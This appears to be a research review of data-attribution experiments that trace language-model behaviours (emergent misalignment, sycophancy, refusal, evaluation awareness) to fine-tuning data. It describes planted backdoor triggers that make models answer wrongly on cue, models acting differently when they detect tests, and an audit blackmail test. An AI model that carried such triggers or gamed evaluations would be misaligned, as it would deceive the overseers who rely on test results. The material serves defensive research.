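Most of these tests use emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that the harmful examples strengthen a villainous persona that the model learned earlier in training.

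Emergent misalignment is a good control because fine-tuning on benign versions of the same data doesn't produce comparable misalignment, so deleting all the harmful examples should remove it. The misalignment also appears on questions unlike the training data, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so an attribution method can't find the cause just by matching topics. Evaluation awareness may have a similarly indirect cause if, as Anthropic guessed for Opus 4.5, it comes from training about users' motives.

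### Retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on each of four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was benign, so the math set, for instance, also contained correct solutions. A language model judge scored the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

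The researchers ranked the examples with ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. The two gradient-based methods used the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly. The researchers then retrained the model without the highest-ranked examples, and separately without the lowest-ranked ones.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and keeping only those examples strengthened it. Training on just the top 10–20% could make a model considerably more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole dataset and about 10 after training on the selected subset.

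Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets. The two methods that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful content is close to what the judge scores. They were less reliable on math, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A plausible reason is that wrong math answers don't resemble evil behavior, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

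The ranking of methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic (it scored about 5), so comparing each training response with the model's own response helped isolate what was new. The same could apply to evaluation awareness, since a model may already have some before SFT. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods on both traits. Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned at all, so there was no misalignment to attribute.

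Kowal and colleagues also deleted whole groups of examples, starting with the most influential. They used a sparse autoencoder to group examples that shared a feature, such as conspiracy theories. Ranking the groups by Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than ranking them by influence functions, mainly when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

The top 10–20% of examples might produce a stronger trait than the full dataset simply because this subset leaves out most of the benign examples. The full datasets were half benign, while a good method's top 10–20% should be almost entirely harmful. A fairer comparison would be with the same number of harmful examples chosen at random.

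### When every example is harmful

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, with no benign examples, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They scored the examples with EK-FAC and with the safety classifier WildGuard. For each deletion, they retrained the model 12 times with different initializations and data orders. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for career advice.

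| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest EK-FAC scores | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

EK-FAC clearly detected something that WildGuard did not. But even its best deletion lowered misalignment by only five points, because the remaining 80% of the examples also instilled the trait.

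Training on a random 5% of the harmful examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. A small subset can therefore cause more misalignment than the full dataset without containing unusually potent examples. The choice of examples still mattered, since one selected 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%.

A few hundred examples were enough to instill the trait, but deleting more than a thousand barely reduced it. So a developer who finds a small set of examples that can produce evaluation awareness hasn't necessarily found a set whose removal would eliminate it.

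The highest- and lowest-scored examples give some idea of what EK-FAC detected. One of the highest was advice to a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest was advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness and overconfidence. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by rating changed misalignment less than selecting them by EK-FAC score.

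The less influential examples may cause less misalignment outside the training domain partly because they are less effective at teaching bad advice in general. A model trained on the least influential 20% gave bad advice within the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all the examples.

The scores also depended on the model. Their rank correlations were 0.75–0.85 between training runs of the same model, but between different models they were mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo, deleting examples based on another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own scores. This is another reason to be careful about using a smaller or older model to score data for evaluation awareness.

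*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* argues more generally that misalignment doesn't come from isolated harmful examples. In its experiments, misalignment depended on how similar the training and test prompts were in structure, how reliably the model had learned the training task, and what the model had seen in pretraining. If so, an example's attribution score describes its effect in one dataset and one model, and may change if either changes.

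### The finance mixture

Rosser and Lee compared more methods on a simpler mixture before applying them to ordinary SFT data. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign chat examples. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores. With a perfect method, these would be all the finance examples. After they retrained the model, GPT-4o judged 100 answers to each of eight questions.

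| Method | Finance examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

The test gives little evidence that EK-FAC was better than chance at reducing misalignment, although it was clearly better than chance at finding finance examples. Misalignment fell by about a third with EK-FAC, but random deletion achieved most of that drop while leaving the proportion of finance examples almost unchanged. The remaining difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling 800 answers per model.

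EK-FAC also removed 191 more finance examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. The removal of benign examples doesn't easily explain this, because EK-FAC removed fewer of them. EK-FAC was therefore better by the usual measure of retrieval but much worse at reducing misalignment, which is what a developer cares about.

One possible reason is that EK-FAC removed the wrong finance examples. Paulo and colleagues' results show that harmful examples can differ a lot in how much misalignment they cause, so a method might separate finance from chat fairly well but leave the most harmful finance examples in place. The two methods may also have removed different benign examples, some of which may have counteracted the trait. The gap could also be due to chance. Six points is too large a difference to come from the sampling of answers alone, but Rosser and Lee report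 no repeated training runs for this test, and models trained on the same data can differ.

Paulo and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. On advice that was half good and half bad, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than deleting WildGuard's top 20%.

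The size of the deletion probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Rosser and Lee removed half of a dataset that was half harmful, so a method with perfect labels would remove every harmful example. Paulo and colleagues removed only 20%, which leaves at least 60% of the harmful examples even with perfect labels. It then matters which harmful examples a method removes, so influence scores could help. Paulo and colleagues also used a contrastive target that gave aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs, which may have made their EK-FAC scores more accurate.

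### Detecting planted instructions

Attribution could also help defend against data poisoning, in which someone secretly adds examples to a fine-tuning set. The planted examples usually teach the model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. This resembles evaluation gaming in that the model has to recognize a cue and change its behavior in response.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, Jiawei Li (2025) tested a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples and labeled those examples positive. Li computed influence scores with EK-FAC before and after adding words that reverse a text's sentiment. The reversal should flip the sign of a normal example's influence, so Li flagged examples whose influence was strong and kept the same sign.

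The method flagged 653 examples, but only 23 of them were planted. Picking 653 at random would have found about 13. Even so, Li reports that after retraining without the flagged examples, the model's rate of positive answers returned to about that of a model trained on clean data. In a second test, on the math dataset GSM8K, the planted examples made up 1% of the data and taught the model to answer "James Bond always wins." Li removed the top 100 examples, only 15 of which were planted, and the retrained model never gave that answer.

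These recoveries are hard to interpret. In the first test, 977 planted examples remained in the data. The few planted examples that Li removed could have been the ones that mattered, or the attack might have been so fragile that deleting any 653 examples would have weakened it. Li doesn't report a random-removal baseline that would distinguish the two. The models were also small (the larger had 1.3 billion parameters), and the first attack had raised the overall rate of positive answers only from 62.1% to 64.4%.

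Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, looked for an even smaller group of 65 or 97 unsafe examples among about 41,600 benign ones, roughly 0.2% of the data. They also added safe responses to unsafe prompts, which makes the search harder. Using the model's own long unsafe answers as the target worked poorly because most of the words in those answers were harmless. So they had a safety classifier flag fewer than 200 training examples, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed unsafe ones as the target instead.

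With this target, gradient similarity detected the unsafe examples better than existing classifiers, and retraining without the top-scored examples made the models safer. However, the safety tests contained only 20 or 30 prompts, so one changed answer moves the result by three to five percentage points. The approach also requires someone to recognize a few of the responsible examples in advance. A developer could recognize responses that mention tests, but perhaps not the other examples that contribute to evaluation awareness.

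The closest analogue to test-dependent behavior comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each labeled as part of a "review set" or a "practice set". Some prompts included a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. In 500 planted examples, the question had the review-set label, the note and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the practice-set label, the note and a correct answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note and a correct answer.

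The model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of review questions that included the note and stayed about 94% accurate on the control prompts. To find the cause, an attribution method had to distinguish the planted examples from near-copies that had the same note but a harmless answer.

Success depended on both the method and the target. TracIn's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.872 when the target was the model's raw score for the wrong answer, 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.104, no better than chance, when it was the loss on the explanation alone. The three other gradient-based methods did not exceed 0.221 with any target. TracIn's advantage may come from its use of earlier checkpoints, since gradients from the planted examples shrink once the model has learned them.

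Deleting TracIn's top 500 examples lowered the rate of planted answers from 80.9% to 5.3%. Deleting all 500 planted examples lowered it to 5.0%, so TracIn worked almost as well as knowing which examples were planted, even though it missed about 80 of them. Deleting the top examples from the other gradient-based methods left the rate near its original level. A developer who had tried only one of those methods might have wrongly concluded that the behavior did not come from a small set of examples.

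TracIn did worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had learned the planted behavior in only about half of the possible cases. It scored 0.464, while a simple comparison of activations scored 0.626. On Qwen, the same comparison had picked the harmless near-copies more often than chance. So the best method for one model can be a poor choice for another, even when the planted behavior is the same.

Kowal and colleagues ran a smaller test with a 33-million-parameter model that they had trained to produce hostile text only when a deployment tag appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and applied Concept Influence to the new features. This found the planted examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946. The result is encouraging for behaviors nobody knows to look for, but the model was tiny, and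 the test measured only retrieval and did not involve retraining.

### How far the results carry to evaluation awareness

Most of the planted sources were large. Harmful examples made up half of the data in the finance mixture and in Kowal and colleagues' datasets, and a tenth in the science questions. If they had been as rare as the known VEA responses are in OLMo 3's SFT data, the finance mixture would have contained about eight harmful examples among 12,000. Pan and colleagues worked closer to this scale, but built their target from examples they had already found.

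The planted examples were also unusually uniform. In the finance mixture, all the harmful examples were about money, while the benign ones were general chat. The LLM judge may have succeeded partly by sorting the data by subject, which a keyword search could probably have done too. OLMo 3's responses with and without VEA aren't as easy to separate by subject, and attribution got worse in the tests by Jiao and colleagues when the data included look-alikes of this kind.

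A judge also relies on signs that are visible in an example's text. Risky financial advice and responses that say "this might be a test" are easy to recognize. Training that encourages a model to think about users' motives might look like good assistant behavior. The judge's perfect result in the finance mixture therefore suggests that a judge could find visible examples of VEA, but it provides little evidence that a judge could find causes that don't mention testing.

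The biggest difference is that the researchers knew in advance that deletion could work. Removing all the finance examples reduced misalignment to zero, but nobody has shown that removing any part of an SFT set would eliminate evaluation awareness. Its source could be spread across many examples, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests is true of sycophancy. In that paper, filtering out 60,000 preference examples failed to reduce sycophancy.

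A more informative control would make the planted source gradually harder to find. Researchers could start with evaluation-aware responses making up half of the data, then reduce them to 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and add unaware responses to the same prompts. At each step, they would compare targeted deletion with random deletion over several seeds. They would also have to check that the planted responses still produced the trait, which they might not at 0.1%. If a method stopped beating random deletion at 1% while the model still showed the trait, the method's failure on OLMo 3's data would not be evidence that evaluation awareness has a diffuse source.

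## Removing top-scored examples from ordinary training data

Researchers who plant the examples responsible for a behavior know that deleting them can remove it, but they can't assume this about ordinary training data. Rosser and Lee's LLM judge eliminated misalignment in the finance mixture. They then tried the same methods on OLMo 3's own SFT data, where the methods did no better than random deletion for most behaviors.

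### Seven behaviors in OLMo 3

Retraining on the full SFT set after every deletion would have taken far too much compute, so Rosser and Lee built a small imitation of OLMo 3's SFT stage. They started from the midtrained 7B model, dropped SFT examples longer than 8,192 tokens, and drew a sample of about 1% that kept the original mix of categories. They then trained a LoRA adapter on these 25,000 examples.

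They picked seven behaviors that the model showed more after SFT than before:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- leaning toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

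Each behavior had its own 100 questions and a rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used to score the answers. Rosser and Lee scored all 25,000 training examples with EK-FAC, activation differences, an LLM judge and a probe. To build the probe, they had OLMo-3-32B write answers that would score very high or very low on the rubric, then trained a classifier to tell them apart by their activations. A training example scored highly on the probe if its average activations resembled those of the high-scoring answers.

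For each method and behavior, the experiment removed the top-scored 10% of examples, retrained the model from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size. A second round removed the top 25%. Targeted deletion clearly reduced only refusal, for which the probe and the LLM judge worked best. For the other six behaviors, no method reliably beat random deletion, and several did worse.

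The one apparent success among the six was deleting the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, which reduced that behavior a lot. But the retrained model had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior too. A removal test for VEA would also need to check that the retrained model still works as an assistant, because a model that no longer writes coherent reasoning has few opportunities to mention being tested.

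The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 50 training examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 examples at a time, and the model validated feelings as often as before. They don't report how many of those 50 were among the deleted examples. Deleting just those 50 with a keyword search would have been a useful test.

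For one combination, both-sides framing and the LLM judge, the researchers deleted progressively more of the data. The behavior declined, but no faster than under random deletion. In the earlier redundancy example, deleting by a good ranking also has little effect at first, but it removes the trait well before random deletion does. Here the judge's ranking never did better than random deletion, so either it was uninformative or the behavior came from nearly all of the data.

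### Training on code alone

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on attribution scores, Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems, and measured the same seven behaviors. Most of them reappeared. A model fine-tuned on only the coding problems presented both sides of political questions and leaned liberal. The effects on bold type and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase.

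This is better evidence against filtering than the failed deletions are. If the coding examples alone can produce a liberal lean, deleting every political conversation from the SFT set won't prevent it, however accurately a method finds those conversations.

Rosser and Lee also tested whether adding examples could restore refusal. When they added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned, and the model refused more than the one they had trained without the top 10%. These examples can therefore teach refusal, and removing them reduces it. Rosser and Lee show this only for refusal.

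They also tried editing the data instead of deleting it. Bold type is easy to find because double asterisks mark it, so they removed the asterisks and retrained. The share of answers containing bold type didn't fall.

### Diffuse teaching or a persona that was already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first, diffuse teaching, is that SFT does teach these behaviors, but each example contributes so little that no filter can isolate the source. The second is that the midtrained model already has one or more assistant personas with these habits, and SFT only elicits them. In that case, almost any assistant-like data would elicit them, including code.

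They lean toward the persona explanation for OLMo 3. The model's midtraining covers 100 billion tokens and already includes instruction-following data and reasoning traces. Some of this data comes from Tulu 3, an older instruction dataset that OLMo 3's SFT set also reuses.

Rosser and Lee then checked how much of the difference between the two models reflected behavior rather than failure to answer. The midtrained model often lost track of the question, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answer, compared with 49% for the retrained model. Failing to answer can make a behavior look weaker, since a model that doesn't answer can't, for example, present both sides. When they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on every behavior, and on some the difference disappeared. Clear differences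 remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, the three behaviors that had been weaker after training on code.

In another test, they took responses from the official fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both models continue. The midtrained model usually showed the behavior too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which SFT therefore seems to have taught.

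The persona explanation doesn't fit the model's habit of validating feelings well. SFT apparently taught this behavior, and the relevant wording is rare in the data, yet filtering didn't remove the behavior. Either the filtering methods missed the responsible examples, or the model learned the behavior from a wider range of examples than those containing that wording.

Because OLMo 3's midtraining data overlap with its SFT data, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version of the model from before midtraining. They had to train it four times as long to get a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings with 10% of the data filtered out, and training on a narrow slice of the data reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both changes would be expected if midtraining had supplied much of the persona. However, the models that showed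 the behaviors less were often worse assistants overall.

A commenter who had worked on phantom transfer, a related effect, suggested that both explanations could be true. In that work, a trait survived the deletion of every sample that looked likely to cause it. The commenter guessed that SFT selects a persona through features scattered across the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the researchers replied that phantom transfer might instead come from subtle differences in meaning, which an expert reader could spot.

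If SFT teaches evaluation awareness diffusely, a developer could have another model rewrite the whole SFT set. If SFT only elicits it, the cause lies in earlier training, and changing the SFT data may do little to reduce it. The continuation test could help show which explanation is right without any retraining. A developer could cut off OLMo 3's responses just before a remark about testing, have the midtrained model continue them, and count how often it makes such a remark.

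### Limits of the small training run

The experiment only roughly imitated SFT. The official model used about a hundred times as much training data as the small version, and it gives a usable answer twice as often (98% of the time). A short LoRA run may mostly elicit what a model can already do, while a full SFT run has more opportunity to teach something new. If so, the experiment overstates how hard it is to filter SFT data.

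The measurements could also have missed moderate effects. If a behavior appears in about half of 100 answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7. An advantage of 10 points over random deletion could easily go unnoticed. Rosser and Lee don't describe repeating the runs with other seeds, which would have required much more compute because retraining already used more than any other step.

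The LLM judge's failure on formatting is weak evidence that no judge could succeed. Apart from the rubric, its instructions were the same for every behavior, and the signs of deference they listed have little to do with bold type. The judge was also supposed to give most ordinary answers a zero. If fewer than 10% of the examples scored above zero, some of the deleted examples would have been picked from those tied at zero.

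The bold-type result has drawn the most direct challenge. A commenter who had Claude attempt a quick replication reported that removing bold type from the right data did help, and said that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data. In the replication, the model used bold type in 69% of answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original, so SFT would have had much less room to increase it. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the code. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the bold-type test should be treated as weak evidence.

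Another commenter thought the post's title claimed too much, and the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. These criticisms apply less to the experiment with coding data than to the deletions, because a judge's mistakes can't explain why a liberal lean appeared after training on code.

### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

If deleting the top-scored examples does not change a model's behavior, it is still unclear whether the attribution method chose the wrong examples. Luo and colleagues tested this by selecting one set of examples and changing it in different ways. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world.

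The experiment used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same 64,000 SFT examples. EK-FAC was used to score the examples by their predicted influence on abstention, with 300 abstention questions as the target. Two sets were selected, each 2.5% of the data: the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, predicted to strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, predicted to weaken it. In one high-scoring example, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined because she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response bluffed.

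Luo and colleagues retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses. For the rewrites, they kept the user's question and replaced the response with one of 80 stock sentences declining to answer or one of 20 agreeing to help. As a baseline, they made the same changes to random sets of examples. All runs used the same data order.

Deleting or doubling the top-scored examples didn't produce the predicted effects. The effects were unstable over the course of training, weren't reliably larger than those of making the same change to random examples, and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. For example, deleting examples that were supposed to strengthen abstention could increase it. Stronger changes, using higher weights or sets of 3,200 examples, didn't produce a consistent trend either.

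Rewriting the same examples had a large effect. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after 1,600 responses were replaced with refusals to answer.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scored rewritten | Lowest-scored rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
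| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect on abstention than rewriting random ones in every model, though the difference was small for Gemma's lowest-scored set. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68–71%. The effect on abstention grew with the number of rewritten examples. Replacing responses with agreement to help reduced abstention.

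The same contrast appeared with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, deleting the 1,600 examples that attribution identified as teaching refusal lowered the safety score from 84.1% to 82.5%, while deleting random examples lowered it to 80.6%. Random deletion also did more damage on the other four benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the same examples to comply with the requests, the HarmBench score dropped to 41.6%. But rewriting random examples lowered it to 63.1%, so about half of the drop did not depend on using attribution to choose the examples.

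This seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's success in filtering refusal. But they deleted at least four times as large a share of the data as Luo and colleagues did, and their best methods were a probe and a judge, while Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC. Filtering refusal may require both the right method and a large enough deletion.

### Why rewriting can succeed where deletion fails

The influence formula from earlier shows how the two results can both hold. For an example with prompt x and response y, it predicts that deletion changes the target by

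−score(x, y)

and that replacing y with a new response y′ changes it by

score(x, y′) − score(x, y)

Deleting an example removes only what its original response contributed to the target. If that response contributes 0.01 and a rewritten one would contribute 0.50, deleting the example lowers the target by 0.01, while rewriting the response raises it by 0.49. Such a difference is plausible because a model learns little from a response to which it already assigns high probability, but a lot from an unexpected one. Thousands of other examples may also teach the same thing as the original response, while few teach what the rewritten one does.

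These formulas describe small changes, and rewriting 1,600 responses isn't one, so Luo and colleagues don't treat rewriting as a test of the influence prediction. They used influence scores only to choose which examples to change.

On OLMo2-1B, rewriting the examples that EK-FAC selected had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those selected by TRAK, simple gradient products or a probe. When the goal was to increase abstention, selecting the examples with the largest absolute scores worked about as well as using signed scores. The examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, some with good responses and some with bad ones. The scores therefore identified examples relevant to abstention but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

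Deletion can therefore fail not only because the scores are inaccurate or too many examples are responsible, but also because a method may find highly relevant prompts whose existing responses contribute little. The scores then don't predict the effect of deletion, but they may still be useful to a developer who is willing to change the responses. They may also carry over between models, since a ranking computed on OLMo2-1B generally beat random selection in the three larger models.

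Rewriting an example requires knowing what a better response would be, which is simple for abstention. For evaluation awareness, the obvious rewrite deletes the remark about testing and keeps the rest. Donnelly and colleagues used this method to train their organism to stop mentioning tests. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, the organism mentioned test questions in 11.0% of responses, compared with 44.5% for the original model, but it still wrote its section sign in 63.2% of responses.

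### Successes and failures with preference data

Filtering has worked better in at least one case of preference training. Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire studied a behavior that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused requests like "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor". After preference training, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

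They ranked the 378,000 preference pairs with the activation method described earlier, removed the top 30,000 (about 8%), and repeated preference training from the SFT checkpoint. On 120 held-out prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%, more than with a gradient-based method, an LLM judge or random deletion. For the smallest deletion, however, the judge and the gradient method did better than the activation method. Scores for math, instruction following and needless refusal didn't get worse.

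Removing the top-ranked pairs worked because, in many of them, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. These pairs were labeled backwards, at least from a safety perspective. When Xiao and Aranguri switched the labels on the top 30,000 instead of deleting them, harmful responses fell by 78% and math performance dropped slightly. As in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, reversing the examples had a larger effect than removing them.

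Their largest reduction came from filtering by source model rather than choosing individual pairs. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and dropping all the data from the four most associated with the behavior lowered harmful responses by 84%, with no loss in math performance.

This kind of side effect also occurs outside OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests.

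The same activation method failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference training. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, chosen by the method's ranking, did not reduce sycophancy. A second method also failed. It scores pairs by how a system prompt describing the behavior changes their probability.

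The data apparently contained nothing for a filter to find. A user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Preferred responses agreed with users no more than rejected ones did. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data discouraged sycophancy.

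The cause seems to be the pair of models that wrote the responses. For half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. In the researchers' test, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

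Training on a random 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset and still get a sycophantic model. This matches the redundancy example, in which deleting examples has almost no effect until few of the responsible ones are left.

The ratio rule gives the wrong answer for evaluation awareness. The same two Qwen models wrote the preference responses that Bharadwaj and Kirk audited, and VEA fell during preference training even though the preferred responses contained more of it.

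Filtering can also fall short when researchers know where a trait comes from. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) changed 5% of the SFT and preference data so that Llama-3.1-8B would learn traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. For broad traits, filtering out the associated tokens was less reliable than three alternatives that left the data in place. The first asked for the trait openly in the training prompt, to make the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. The second steered the model's activations during training, and the third corrected the reward for the trait.

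The behavior that Xiao and Aranguri removed had explicit examples, many of them mislabeled, and appeared only on a narrow kind of prompt. Sycophancy had no explicit examples and came from a general difference between two models. VEA in OLMo 3 may resemble both, since DeepSeek-R1's responses could have taught explicit remarks as well as a broader habit. Replacing those responses with another model's would address both possible causes, but it would also change much else about OLMo 3.

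### Direct tests on evaluation awareness

No published study appears to have deleted the responses that mention evaluation from an SFT set, retrained the model and measured its VEA. None appears to have computed attribution scores for VEA either. Bharadwaj and Kirk found VEA in 21% of SFT responses to safety prompts. Those responses are the most obvious candidates for removal, but Bharadwaj and Kirk didn't retrain without them.

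The closest thing to a removal test is still Anthropic's deletion of training data for Claude Opus 4.5. The deletion left verbalized evaluation awareness (VEA) at about the level of Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic calls it "partially, though not entirely, effective" because Anthropic also wanted to reduce how much evaluation awareness influenced the model's behavior.

To measure that influence, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness and checked whether the model behaved worse. This had moderately increased misaligned behavior in Sonnet 4.5. In Opus 4.5, misaligned behavior rose modestly in automated audits, but suppressing random features also raised it, though by less. Of three tests that tempt an agent to misbehave, only the blackmail test showed any increase, and it was slight. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behavior noticeably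 less than Sonnet 4.5's.

If that is right, removing data may have reduced evaluation gaming without reducing VEA, the opposite of the failure in which a model stops mentioning tests but continues to game them. The evidence is inexact because Anthropic used somewhat different representations and tests for the two models. It also reports no random deletion for comparison. Anthropic chose the data by suspicion rather than by attribution scores, so even a clear success would have supported its staff's judgment and not an attribution method.

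*Where Do LLM Values Come From* cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. The paper gives this as an example of tracing a known behavior to its data. A model that mistakes details from a story for facts about its own situation lacks situational awareness in one respect, but the finding isn't about recognizing tests.

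Copying Rosser and Lee's setup wouldn't be enough to test VEA. A random 25,000 examples from OLMo 3's SFT set would include only about 17 of the 1,400 responses known to contain VEA, perhaps too few for the model to learn the habit. Including all 1,400 would solve that problem, but it would raise their share of the data from less than 0.1% to almost 6%, making the test resemble the ones with planted examples.

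Training on code alone would be a better first step. Researchers could take OLMo 3's coding examples, use a judge to discard any that mention being evaluated, fine-tune the midtrained model on the rest, and measure VEA on safety prompts. If VEA rose about as much as it does with the full dataset, deleting the 1,400 responses could hardly eliminate it. If it stayed low, as refusal did, the increase would depend on the examples left out, and attribution could be used to look for the ones responsible.

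### Predicted and observed effects

The scores in these studies predicted a ranking or a direction. No study reports a predicted drop in percentage points for a set of deleted examples, so the table compares the expected direction with the result. For Anthropic's deletion, the prediction came from the company's suspicion, not a score.

| Study | Change to the training data | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
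|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser and Lee, six behaviors | Delete top 10% or 25% of 25,000 SFT examples | Larger drop than with random deletion | No reliable advantage over random deletion |
| Rosser and Lee, refusal | Same | Larger drop than with random deletion | Larger drop, mainly with the probe and the LLM judge |
| Luo and colleagues, abstention | Delete the 2.5% of SFT examples that supposedly strengthen it | Less abstention | Unstable, sometimes more abstention |
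| Luo and colleagues, safety refusal | Delete the 2.5% that supposedly strengthen it | Lower safety scores than with random deletion | Higher safety scores than with random deletion on five benchmarks |
| Luo and colleagues, abstention | Rewrite responses in the highest- or lowest-scored 2.5% as abstentions | More abstention (not an influence prediction) | Up 7–21 points, compared with 0–6 for random examples |
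| Goodfire, harmful compliance | Delete top 30,000 of 378,000 preference pairs | Fewer harmful responses | Down 63% |
| Goodfire, harmful compliance | Switch the labels on the same pairs | Fewer harmful responses | Down 78% |
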